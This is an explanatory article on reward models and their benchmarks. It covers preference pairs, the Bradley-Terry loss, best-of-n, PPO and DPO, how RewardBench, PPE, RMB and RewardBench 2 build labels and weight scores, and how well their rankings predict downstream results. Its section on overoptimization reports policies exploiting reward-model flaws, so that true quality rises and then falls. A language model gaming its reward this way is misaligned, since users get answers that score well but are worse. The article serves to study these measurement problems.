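# Reward model benchmarks and leaderboards, and why their rankings mislead

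## What is a reward model, and what does a benchmark test?

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt in place of human judges when developers train a language model or pick its best answer. Most reward models are themselves language models, trained further on records of which answers people preferred. They are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with answers and a label marking the better one, and a leaderboard ranks reward models by how often their scores match those labels.

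*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose recipe later work took as its starting point. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy during this training, so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

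### From preference pairs to a score

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response that somebody labelled better, and a rejected response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its pairs through chat. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful one, and continued the conversation from there. Rankings can also be split into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

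To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the chosen response a score $r_c$ and the rejected response a score $r_r$, the probability that a person would pick the chosen one is

$$P = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

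$$-\log P = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c}\right)$$

For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen response might explain that air scatters short wavelengths more strongly, while the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the sea. Early in training, the reward model might give the chosen response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is −1, so P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, which leads to a large update to the model. Later the scores might be 2.0 and 0.0, which makes P 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same result, because only the gap enters the formula. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point before reinforcement learning. They shifted all scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

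Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two answers' scores behaves like a probability, and found that it did so closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. They also found that accuracy dropped when both answers in a pair scored highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data, which is a problem because a successful policy produces good answers.

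Real pairs are less clear-cut than the one about the sky. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaged the score gap between the two replies in each pair. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address beat a reply that offered one by 9.16 points, which means near certainty. Two almost interchangeable questions about a running routine were 0.0027 points apart, which means roughly even odds. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average gave the higher score to the reply labeled worse, even though they had trained on those labels.

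Reward models come in two main kinds. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer with a layer that produces a single score. Scalar models are fast, which matters in training runs that produce a constant stream of new answers to score.

A generative judge is a language model that writes a verdict or a rating, often after writing out its reasoning. It is slower, and its verdicts are often comparisons between answers, which *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a poor fit for training algorithms that expect a number.

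### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model itself doesn't change. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 answers per prompt.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. In the classic version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers somewhat more probable, over many rounds. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

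$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.05, the value that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used in *RewardBench 2*, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable than at the start loses about 0.35 points. The average of that log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

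Much recent work replaces PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

A third route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The pairs still need labels, and in online DPO a reward model provides them: the policy generates two new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the ranked pair goes into the DPO loss. When Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this with generative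 judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in swapped order, and discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since the ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's works as a score, and leaderboards have ranked many such models.

Some training needs no reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on prompts whose answers a program could always check, so the developers avoided using a reward model whose noise "could dominate the gradient signal". Most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics, checking programs reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 3 hours instead of 180 minutes, as Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*.

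In all these uses, a reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimizing for high scores also favours answers it overrates. Overoptimization begins when further gains in the reward model's score no longer improve true quality, or reduce it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs, which were used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimized a policy against the small models while tracking the gold score. With both best-of-n sampling and PPO, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to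 each reward model (this β is unrelated to PPO's). The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point more searching makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, while the drift penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. Those were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has persisted. In one of Raychev and colleagues' 2026 runs, a policy's rating under the reference evaluator rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

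### What accuracy counts

Benchmarks mostly report accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model scores the chosen response highest. In the sky example, scores of 2.0 and 0.0 count as a win, and so would 0.01 and 0.00. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap, though the training loss depends on it and PPO uses it.

A reward model that assigns scores at random picks the chosen response 50% of the time when each item has two responses, and 25% of the time when an item has one chosen response and three rejected ones, as most items in RewardBench 2 do. Percentages from the two formats are therefore not comparable. A model that scores the chosen response above a rejected one 80% of the time would score it above all three only 51% of the time if the three comparisons were independent (0.8 cubed). In practice the figure should be somewhat higher, because a chosen response with a high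 score tends to outscore all three.

Accuracy is an appealing measure because scoring a few thousand stored answers takes far less computing than a full training run for every candidate reward model. Malik and colleagues say a good benchmark should predict downstream performance, meaning how good the answers are once the reward model has been used for training or for best-of-n sampling, and so avoid the computing needed to measure it directly.

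### Why benchmarks appeared in 2024

The research institute Ai2 released *RewardBench*, the first broad public test for reward models, in March 2024. In its announcement, Ai2 noted that few systematic evaluations existed. Developers had been testing their reward models on data from earlier RLHF projects, chiefly the held-out parts of Anthropic's helpfulness data, OpenAI's summarization comparisons and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

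Accuracy on this leftover data had a low ceiling. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind RewardBench, put the ceiling at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels. OpenAI's contractors agreed among themselves 72.6% of the time, and the InstructGPT reward models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, so by that standard the models had almost no room to improve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels carry no signal, because the annotator had no preference to report.

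The 60 to 70% is only a rule of thumb. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose answer A. Two annotators picked at random agree 68% of the time, but a reward model that always ranks A first matches a random annotator's label 80% of the time. The true ceiling can therefore lie above the agreement rate, and the strongest reward models in Lambert and colleagues' results averaged about 75% across four older test sets. One of those sets, a small set of hand-written comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, probably has cleaner labels than the others. But the older sets could not tell good reward models apart. The top seven models in the same results ranged from 78.7 to 89.0 on RewardBench's overall score but only from 71.4 to 75.3 on the older sets, and the model that did best on the older sets came sixth overall.

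A second problem was that the leftover test sets came from the same sources as popular training data, so the surest way to score well, as Zhilin Wang observes, was to overfit to the matching training set. At least two well-known reward models of the time, UltraRM and PairRM, had been trained on those sources. Newer preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar did not solve this because they had no test sets.

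In response, Lambert and colleagues released pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason someone can verify, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. They also released a public leaderboard, which covered more than 80 models by the time of the paper. RM-Bench, RMB and PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) followed later in 2024, and RewardBench 2 in 2025.

Even a cleaner benchmark tests only accuracy. Lambert and colleagues wrote that relating RewardBench scores to usefulness in RLHF remained a "crucial next step". In later experiments on creative writing by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate at every model size than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate judge reached the higher peak rating. The ratings came from another trained model, not from people,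 so they do not settle which policy readers would prefer. But they do cast doubt on the assumption behind choosing from a leaderboard, that the higher-ranked of two reward models is the better one to use.

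## How are benchmark responses chosen, labelled and scored?

A reward model's place on a leaderboard depends partly on where the benchmark's builders got the answers, who or what they used to mark the better one, and how they turned thousands of wins and losses into one score. Those decisions can reverse a ranking. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 RewardBench results, the scalar reward model ArmoRM scored 89.0, Eurus-RM-7b 81.6 and Starling-RM-34B 81.4. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the same three models on their own benchmark, where Starling-RM-34B came first and ArmoRM last.

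### How builders make pairs, and what the labels guarantee

The quickest way to make a pair is to give one prompt to a strong language model and a weak one, and label the strong model's answer as better. The easiest part of RewardBench is 100 such pairs. The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed baseline. The chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo, which had won 97.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, which had won 26.5%.

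This label guarantees only that the chosen response comes from a model that is better on average. Lambert and colleagues therefore read the pairs and discarded those in which the strong model had failed too. For example, they discarded a pair of chocolate chip cookie recipes because both contained mistakes. The checkers could not skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the benchmark artificially easy.

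Other RewardBench pairs come from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 10. The team paired high-rated answers with low-rated answers to the same prompt, read every pair, and threw out about 10%. Some of the remaining labels are still doubtful. One prompt asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a passage about the rainforest. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen response counts two and the rejected response counts one, so the chosen response is wrong but closer. In the hardest MT-Bench pairs, which set ratings of 7 or 8 against ratings of 5 or 6, the answers differed mostly in style, and the team kept GPT-4's ratings as long as it could see some reason for them.

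Pairing a correct reference answer with a faulty one makes the label more reliable, because one answer is known to be right and the other wrong. RewardBench's coding pairs cover 164 programming problems in each of six languages. Each pair sets working code against a version with a bug, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). For mathematics, 447 pairs set a reference solution against a wrong answer from a fine-tuned GPT-4. These labels are just as reliable, but the right and wrong answers come from different sources, and Lambert and colleagues concede that formatting may reveal which one is right.

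A rejected response can also be a good answer to a slightly different question. A builder rewrites the prompt, has a language model answer the new version, and presents that answer as a reply to the original. In one item from RewardBench 2, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response gives them. The rejected responses discuss what the bombings did to international relations, the environment and American public opinion. All are fluent and on a related subject, so a reward model has to compare the answer with the prompt. RewardBench contains similar pairs from a test set called LLMBar, and some strong models did poorly on them. For example, Starling-RM-34B was right on 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31.3% of the pairs that use a neighbouring prompt, far below chance.

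This label is correct if the rewrite changed what the user was asking for. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method worked, but did not check every item it produced.

Benchmark builders can also ask language models to write answers with errors. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues did this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, which told models to include subtle factual mistakes. One answer about the difference between Test cricket and one-day cricket included an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. But a model may ignore such an instruction, or get facts wrong without it. GPT-4o therefore judged the accuracy of each answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team dropped the items on which the two disagreed, about 30% of the total, and spot-checked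 the rest. Both models can still be wrong about the same fact, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

Requested errors were easier to spot than natural ones. When Malik and colleagues tried versions of the factuality set with different kinds of rejected responses, reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors. That version would have been small, so the final set mixes the two kinds, with 269 requested and 213 natural.

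In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to using deliberately created errors at all, because doing so biases how errors look and where they occur. They instead sample many ordinary answers from one language model and use a program to check which are correct. For a coding problem, the program runs a set of tests on each answer and labels the answers that pass as correct. A reward model then has to tell apart answers with the same general style, much as it would during training.

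Here the label means only that the final result passed the check, whatever the reasoning, clarity or tone. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer the correct answer. A language model can also guess the right option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning. To limit this, Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct.

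RewardBench 2 uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only the chosen response complies. Malik and colleagues took all the responses to each such prompt from the same language model to keep their general quality roughly constant. Otherwise, a good answer that ignores the emoji rule might be compared with a poor one that follows it, and nobody can say in general which is better.

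For open-ended mathematics questions from real users, no program could check the answers reliably enough. The team sampled five answers from each of several language models, treated the most common result as correct, and used a small language model to compare the other answers with it. People then checked every item. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response calls it acute and scalene, while the rejected ones call it obtuse.

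Human votes are another kind of label. PPE takes them from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, perhaps from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and picks one. Each vote shows that one person preferred one answer on one occasion. Votes are the closest of these labels to what reward models are supposed to predict, but also the noisiest, since nobody asked the voters to check any facts. In Frick and colleagues' results, the best performer was a panel of language models acting as judges, which matched 68.6% of the votes.

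The cheapest substitute for human votes is to have a language model rate the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did to label RMB. For a prompt such as "causes of headache", GPT-4 Turbo first listed five features of a good answer, then rated each candidate answer on a five-point scale for how well it showed them. The team paired answers with different ratings, but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more as too easy.

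This label guarantees only that GPT-4 Turbo rated one answer higher. Three annotators who compared a sample of the pairs agreed with 75.4% of the labels for helpfulness and 78.0% of those for harmlessness. These rates are not low by comparison, since the annotators agreed with only 74.8% of RewardBench's helpfulness labels, which people had checked by hand. A more specific worry is that GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4 Turbo, came top of RMB. It may be the best judge, or it may partly favour the same kinds of answers as GPT-4 Turbo, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

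Safety labels record a policy about how an assistant should behave. In RewardBench 2, the chosen response refuses a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. In RewardBench, the chosen response gives advice to a novelist who wants help describing an assassination, and the rejected response refuses. Other developers could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which views were still shifting, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human. Zhou and colleagues also asked which of two harmless answers was better. A flat refusal may suit a request about violent crime, but a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should also show some care.

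### Four benchmarks

The four benchmarks combine these methods in different ways.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of prompts | Responses per item | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts | Mostly existing test sets | 2 | Several methods, with checks by hand |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 votes | Chatbot Arena users | 2 | Users' votes |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | Five existing benchmarks | 32 | Programs |
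| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs | Mostly real chatbot conversations | 2, or a winner and at least two losers | GPT-4 Turbo |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unseen prompts from real users | Usually 4 | A different method in each domain |

RewardBench has four main sections. Chat (358 pairs) tests whether a reward model can recognise a thorough, correct answer. Chat Hard (456) contains the closely rated MT-Bench answers and the LLMBar pairs. Safety (740) covers requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) contains the coding and mathematics pairs. A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,000 comparisons from the older test sets that RewardBench was meant to improve on. The later benchmark RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts, with answers that differ in style and length.

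PPE consists of two benchmarks, one of which uses human votes. For that one, Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 popular language models, sampling so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then selected 16,038 of the remaining comparisons, with votes from 6,120 people. A little over half of the prompts are in English, and the rest cover more than a hundred other languages. Because of the filtering, this part of PPE is a poor test of how a reward model handles dangerous requests.

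For the correctness part, the team took up to 500 prompts from each of five established benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered every prompt 32 times. For each model, the team dropped the prompts that were too easy or too hard and kept up to 128 from each benchmark. This left 2,555 items, each with 32 answers from a single model, for a total of 81,760 answers.

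Zhou and colleagues designed RMB to cover a broad range of situations. They sorted prompts, mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, into 49 scenarios. Of these, 37 concern helpfulness in tasks such as translation, role play and summarising, and 12 concern harmlessness in areas such as privacy, hate and self-harm. All the prompts are in English, and 14 language models of widely varying strength wrote the answers. The paper gives a total of 3,197 prompts in one place, but its separate counts for helpfulness and harmlessness add up to 3,155.

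As well as pairs, RMB has a best-of-n set, in which each item consists of a winner and a list of losers. The reward model gets credit only if it places the winner above every loser:

$$\text{BoN accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(\text{winner}_i,\text{loser}_{ij})$$

M is the number of items, $P_i$ is the number of losers in item i, and g is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner and 0 if it doesn't. A single mistake makes the product zero. GPT-4o, for example, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

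RewardBench 2, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the name RewardEval, has six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495, including the atomic bomb question) and ties (102). The prompts for factuality, instruction following, mathematics and focus, about 70% of the total, come from previously unreleased WildChat conversations. Malik and colleagues also compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap. They wanted to avoid testing reward models on the same questions that developers later use to test the finished policy. PPE's correctness set does use such questions, though its format makes it easy to swap in a new benchmark.

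Outside the ties domain, each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues chose this format to leave more room between chance accuracy and the best models' scores.

### The Ties score

The ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score red, green and violet about equally, and all of them clearly above brown. Accuracy can't test whether correct answers score about equally, so Malik and colleagues combined two checks into a weighted score. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

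Suppose one reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.8, violet 4.7 and brown 3.0. Every correct answer beats brown by at least 1.7, and the correct answers are at most 0.3 apart, so this model passes both checks. Suppose another gives red 7.0, green 5.0, violet 3.5 and brown 3.0. The order is still right, but violet is only 0.5 above brown and 3.5 below red. A policy trained on these scores would gain much more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet. It would learn to answer "red" every time and learn comparatively little about which colours are in the rainbow.

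### From wins and losses to a ranking

Each benchmark now has to combine its results, and the weights it uses can decide who ranks above whom. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues computed the overall RewardBench score by counting each of the four main sections fully and the older test sets at half weight, because those sets were noisy and their tasks poorly defined. The weights add up to 4.5. ArmoRM scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets, which gives

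$$\frac{96.9+76.8+92.2+97.3+0.5\times 74.3}{4.5}=\frac{400.35}{4.5}\approx 89.0$$

Leaving out the older sets changes the order further down the table. The benchmark teams published the scores used below, but not the recalculations.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets | Published score | Without older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
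| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 |

RM-Mistral-7B leads stablelm-2-12b-chat by about two points when the older sets count at half weight, as Lambert and colleagues chose, but trails it by more than one point when those sets are left out. The two models tie at a weight of about 0.19, so the order flips only for someone who trusts the older sets much less than Lambert and colleagues did. Counting the older sets at half weight also in effect penalises DPO models, including stablelm-2-12b-chat, a chatbot, because DPO models generally did badly on those sets, often scoring close to chance.

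A few models in the same table have no score on the older sets. Their overall scores match a plain average of the four main sections, so the table mixes two formulas. One of these models, the generative judge Prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, has 75.3 and ranks just above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which has 74.8. On the four main sections alone, Nous-Hermes would have 77.2 and rank above Prometheus.

Scores are also weighted within sections. Lambert and colleagues gave mathematics and code equal shares of the Reasoning score, even though there are more than twice as many coding pairs as mathematics pairs. Because Chat is small and Reasoning is large, one Chat pair affects the overall score about 5.5 times as much as one coding pair. Among the older sets, one with 221 comparisons counts as much as one with 9,000.

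RMB's overall score is the average of four numbers, the pairwise and best-of-n results for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o comes first with 0.738 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth with 0.706, although Claude has the best results on helpfulness. Harmlessness makes up half of the score but only 12 of the 49 scenarios. Weighting helpfulness and harmlessness by their number of scenarios would put Claude first with 0.740, ahead of GPT-4o with 0.732. Weighting them by their number of prompts would keep GPT-4o just ahead, at 0.734 against 0.729.

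Malik and colleagues score RewardBench 2 by averaging its six domain scores equally, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much in total as the 495 on focus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5, slightly above the 78.4 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller scalar reward model. Gemini does better on instructions and mathematics, which have few prompts, while the Skywork model does better on focus, which has the most. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 84.4 to 80.4.

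Averaging over domains is reasonable when builders could find only a few prompts for an important domain. But a lead of one or two points may then depend entirely on how much weight emoji rules get relative to staying on topic. A developer who knows what the policy is for can do better by weighting the domain scores to suit that use.

Frick and colleagues computed 12 metrics across 12 domains, then checked which ones predicted the results of actual training. On the human votes, the metrics include accuracy with ties excluded and how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matches the voters' ranking. On the correctness set, accuracy is calculated from five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Another metric for this set, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones across all possible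 cut-offs.

The 32 samples per prompt also allow a test that resembles best-of-n sampling. For each k from 1 to 32, Frick and colleagues computed how often the highest-scoring of k answers was correct. With a perfect reward model, this rate rises as k grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a correct answer, but overoptimization can make it rise and then fall when the model is flawed. Frick and colleagues recorded the peak rate and the rate at k = 32, and the difference shows how far it fell. On the coding problems, the rate fell in this way for many reward models.

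### Can other people reproduce the scores?

RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues released their code, their data and the score that each reward model gave to each answer. They kept private companies' reward models on the public leaderboard but left them out of the paper because outsiders could not reproduce those results.

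RewardBench reports no error bars, on the grounds that scores should vary only a little between runs. But it gives UltraRM-13b a Chat Hard score of 58.6 in one table and 55.5 in another, and Safety scores of 54.3 and 56.0, without explaining the differences. The 3.1-point difference in Chat Hard changes the overall score by about 0.7. That wouldn't change which open model came first in the 2024 table, where ArmoRM led the others by more than three points, but it could change the order further down, where three models share a score of 73.4.

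The scores of DPO models are harder to reproduce because they also depend on the probabilities of the model from which training started, called the reference model. Some developers never said which reference model they used. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but wrong one, accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

They also tried scoring answers with the DPO model's own probabilities, without a reference model. The average score of each of the 14 models they tested this way fell by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Part of the reason is that the log probability of an answer is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so longer answers tend to get lower scores whatever their quality. However, three Qwen chat models gained between 25 and 36 points on the Chat section while losing about 30 on Chat Hard.

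A generative judge's score similarly depends on its instructions. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked each judge, in separate tests, to pick the best of four answers and to rate each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that tied for first place with one other earned half a point, and one that tied with two others earned a third. The leaderboard shows the higher of each judge's two scores, so someone who repeats the test with the other method should expect a lower score.

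## Does a higher score mean better picks in best-of-n sampling?

To test whether a benchmark's ranking is useful, researchers use each ranked reward model in the same way, measure how good the resulting answers are, and calculate the correlation between those results and the benchmark scores. Most studies report either Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when the results rise in a straight line with the scores, or Spearman's, which is 1 when the results and the scores put the reward models in the same order. A value near 0 means that the scores don't predict the results.

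Testing reward models with best-of-n sampling takes much less compute than testing them with PPO, because the generator (the language model that writes the answers) writes them only once and every reward model then scores the same set. This allowed Malik and colleagues to test 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. They carried out 17 PPO runs, each of which took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. RewardBench 2 itself takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and half an hour for one with 70 billion.

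Accuracy should count most directly in best-of-n sampling. Only the order of the answers matters, so a reward model that scores the best answer 0.01 points above the next does as well as one that scores it 2 points above. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because a model that orders every pair correctly ranks the best of the n answers first. But they also show that in reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a much less accurate one.

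Real reward models are far from perfect, though, and benchmarks test them on different answers from the ones they will later choose among. We therefore need to measure whether a higher score still means better picks.

### The RewardBench 2 study

Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small Ai2 model trained to imitate example answers but not trained on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), PopQA (factual recall), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). Each reward model scored all the answers, and the team graded only the one it scored highest for each prompt. Across reward models, the average grade on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on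 RewardBench 2.

That is a strong correlation. If scores and results both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reward models would also make the better picks about 84% of the time.

Of the benchmark's domains, factuality predicted the results best. Malik and colleagues think this is because spotting false statements helps in many kinds of task. The mathematics domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. The focus and ties domains were less predictive, since none of the seven tests directly requires those skills. The benchmark also predicted results on IFEval and PopQA less well, even though it has domains for precise instructions and factuality. Results on these two tests were also only weakly related to results on the other five, so the problem may be the tests rather than the benchmark.

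The correlation also depends on which reward models are in the sample. Malik and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of scores, and almost any benchmark can tell a terrible reward model from a good one. How much this matters is visible in the 17 reward models that they also used for PPO, for which they published best-of-n results beside scores on five benchmarks. They had deliberately trained three of the 17 on data with flipped labels. The published figures give these Pearson correlations with the best-of-n results:

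| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

All five benchmarks appear to be excellent predictors of best-of-n performance when the three bad reward models are included. Excluding those models leaves RewardBench a poor predictor and RewardBench 2 a moderate one. Much of this drop comes from two reward models trained only on a preference dataset from the developer Skywork. One of them scored 65.8 on RewardBench 2 but averaged only 49.2 in best-of-n, slightly below the 49.8 averaged by a reward model that was trained on flipped labels and scored 41.4 on the benchmark.

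Fourteen closely related reward models are too few to say which benchmark is best. PPE's correctness set also has an advantage, because it takes prompts from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven tests. But the drop in the last column suggests that 0.87 overstates how well RewardBench 2 separates reward models that are all reasonably good.

Developers usually want to know which reward model is best, and a correlation says surprisingly little about that. Imagine 113 reward models whose benchmark ranks and best-of-n ranks agree perfectly, except that the one in first place on the benchmark makes the worst picks of all. The correlation is still 0.95. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out the general limit. With K candidates, a correlation r can rule out the worst possible choice only if

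$$1-r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

For 113 reward models, r would have to be at least 0.987. This is a worst case, and Viola shows that an evaluator with random errors typically does far better. In the sample of 17, the three reward models that scored highest on RewardBench 2 were also the three best at picking answers, in the same order.

### Does the result hold for stronger generators?

Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak generator because the stronger ones they tried (Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct) gave too many correct answers. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a random pick is right 94% of the time, and even a perfect reward model can add only six percentage points, compared with 50 if eight are correct. With the stronger generators, results on the seven tests also stopped correlating with one another, which suggests that the remaining differences between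 reward models were mostly noise.

A weak generator makes the differences easier to measure, and *VideoScore2* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, avoided very strong generators for the same reason. But the 0.87 may not hold for a developer who wants better answers, because they will usually start from a strong model, whose mistakes are fewer and may be harder to spot.

Another solution is to give strong generators harder tests, as Zhou and colleagues did when they validated RMB. Small models such as Yi-1.5-6B-Chat answered the prompts in MixEval, a general test, and AdvBench, a safety test. Much larger models, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V2.5, answered the prompts in MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard. Each reward model picked from five answers per prompt. For the easier tests, the team also tried a mix in which five different small models wrote one answer each.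 They didn't do this with large models because reward models tended to favour one particular model's answers.

RMB's rankings correlated positively with the best-of-n results across the tests, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. Within RMB, the lists with one winner and several losers generally predicted the results better than the pairs did, perhaps because, like best-of-n sampling, they require the reward model to put one answer above all the others. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving less weight to doubtful items, those on which two large language models disagreed or gave inconsistent answers over 20 votes, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions.

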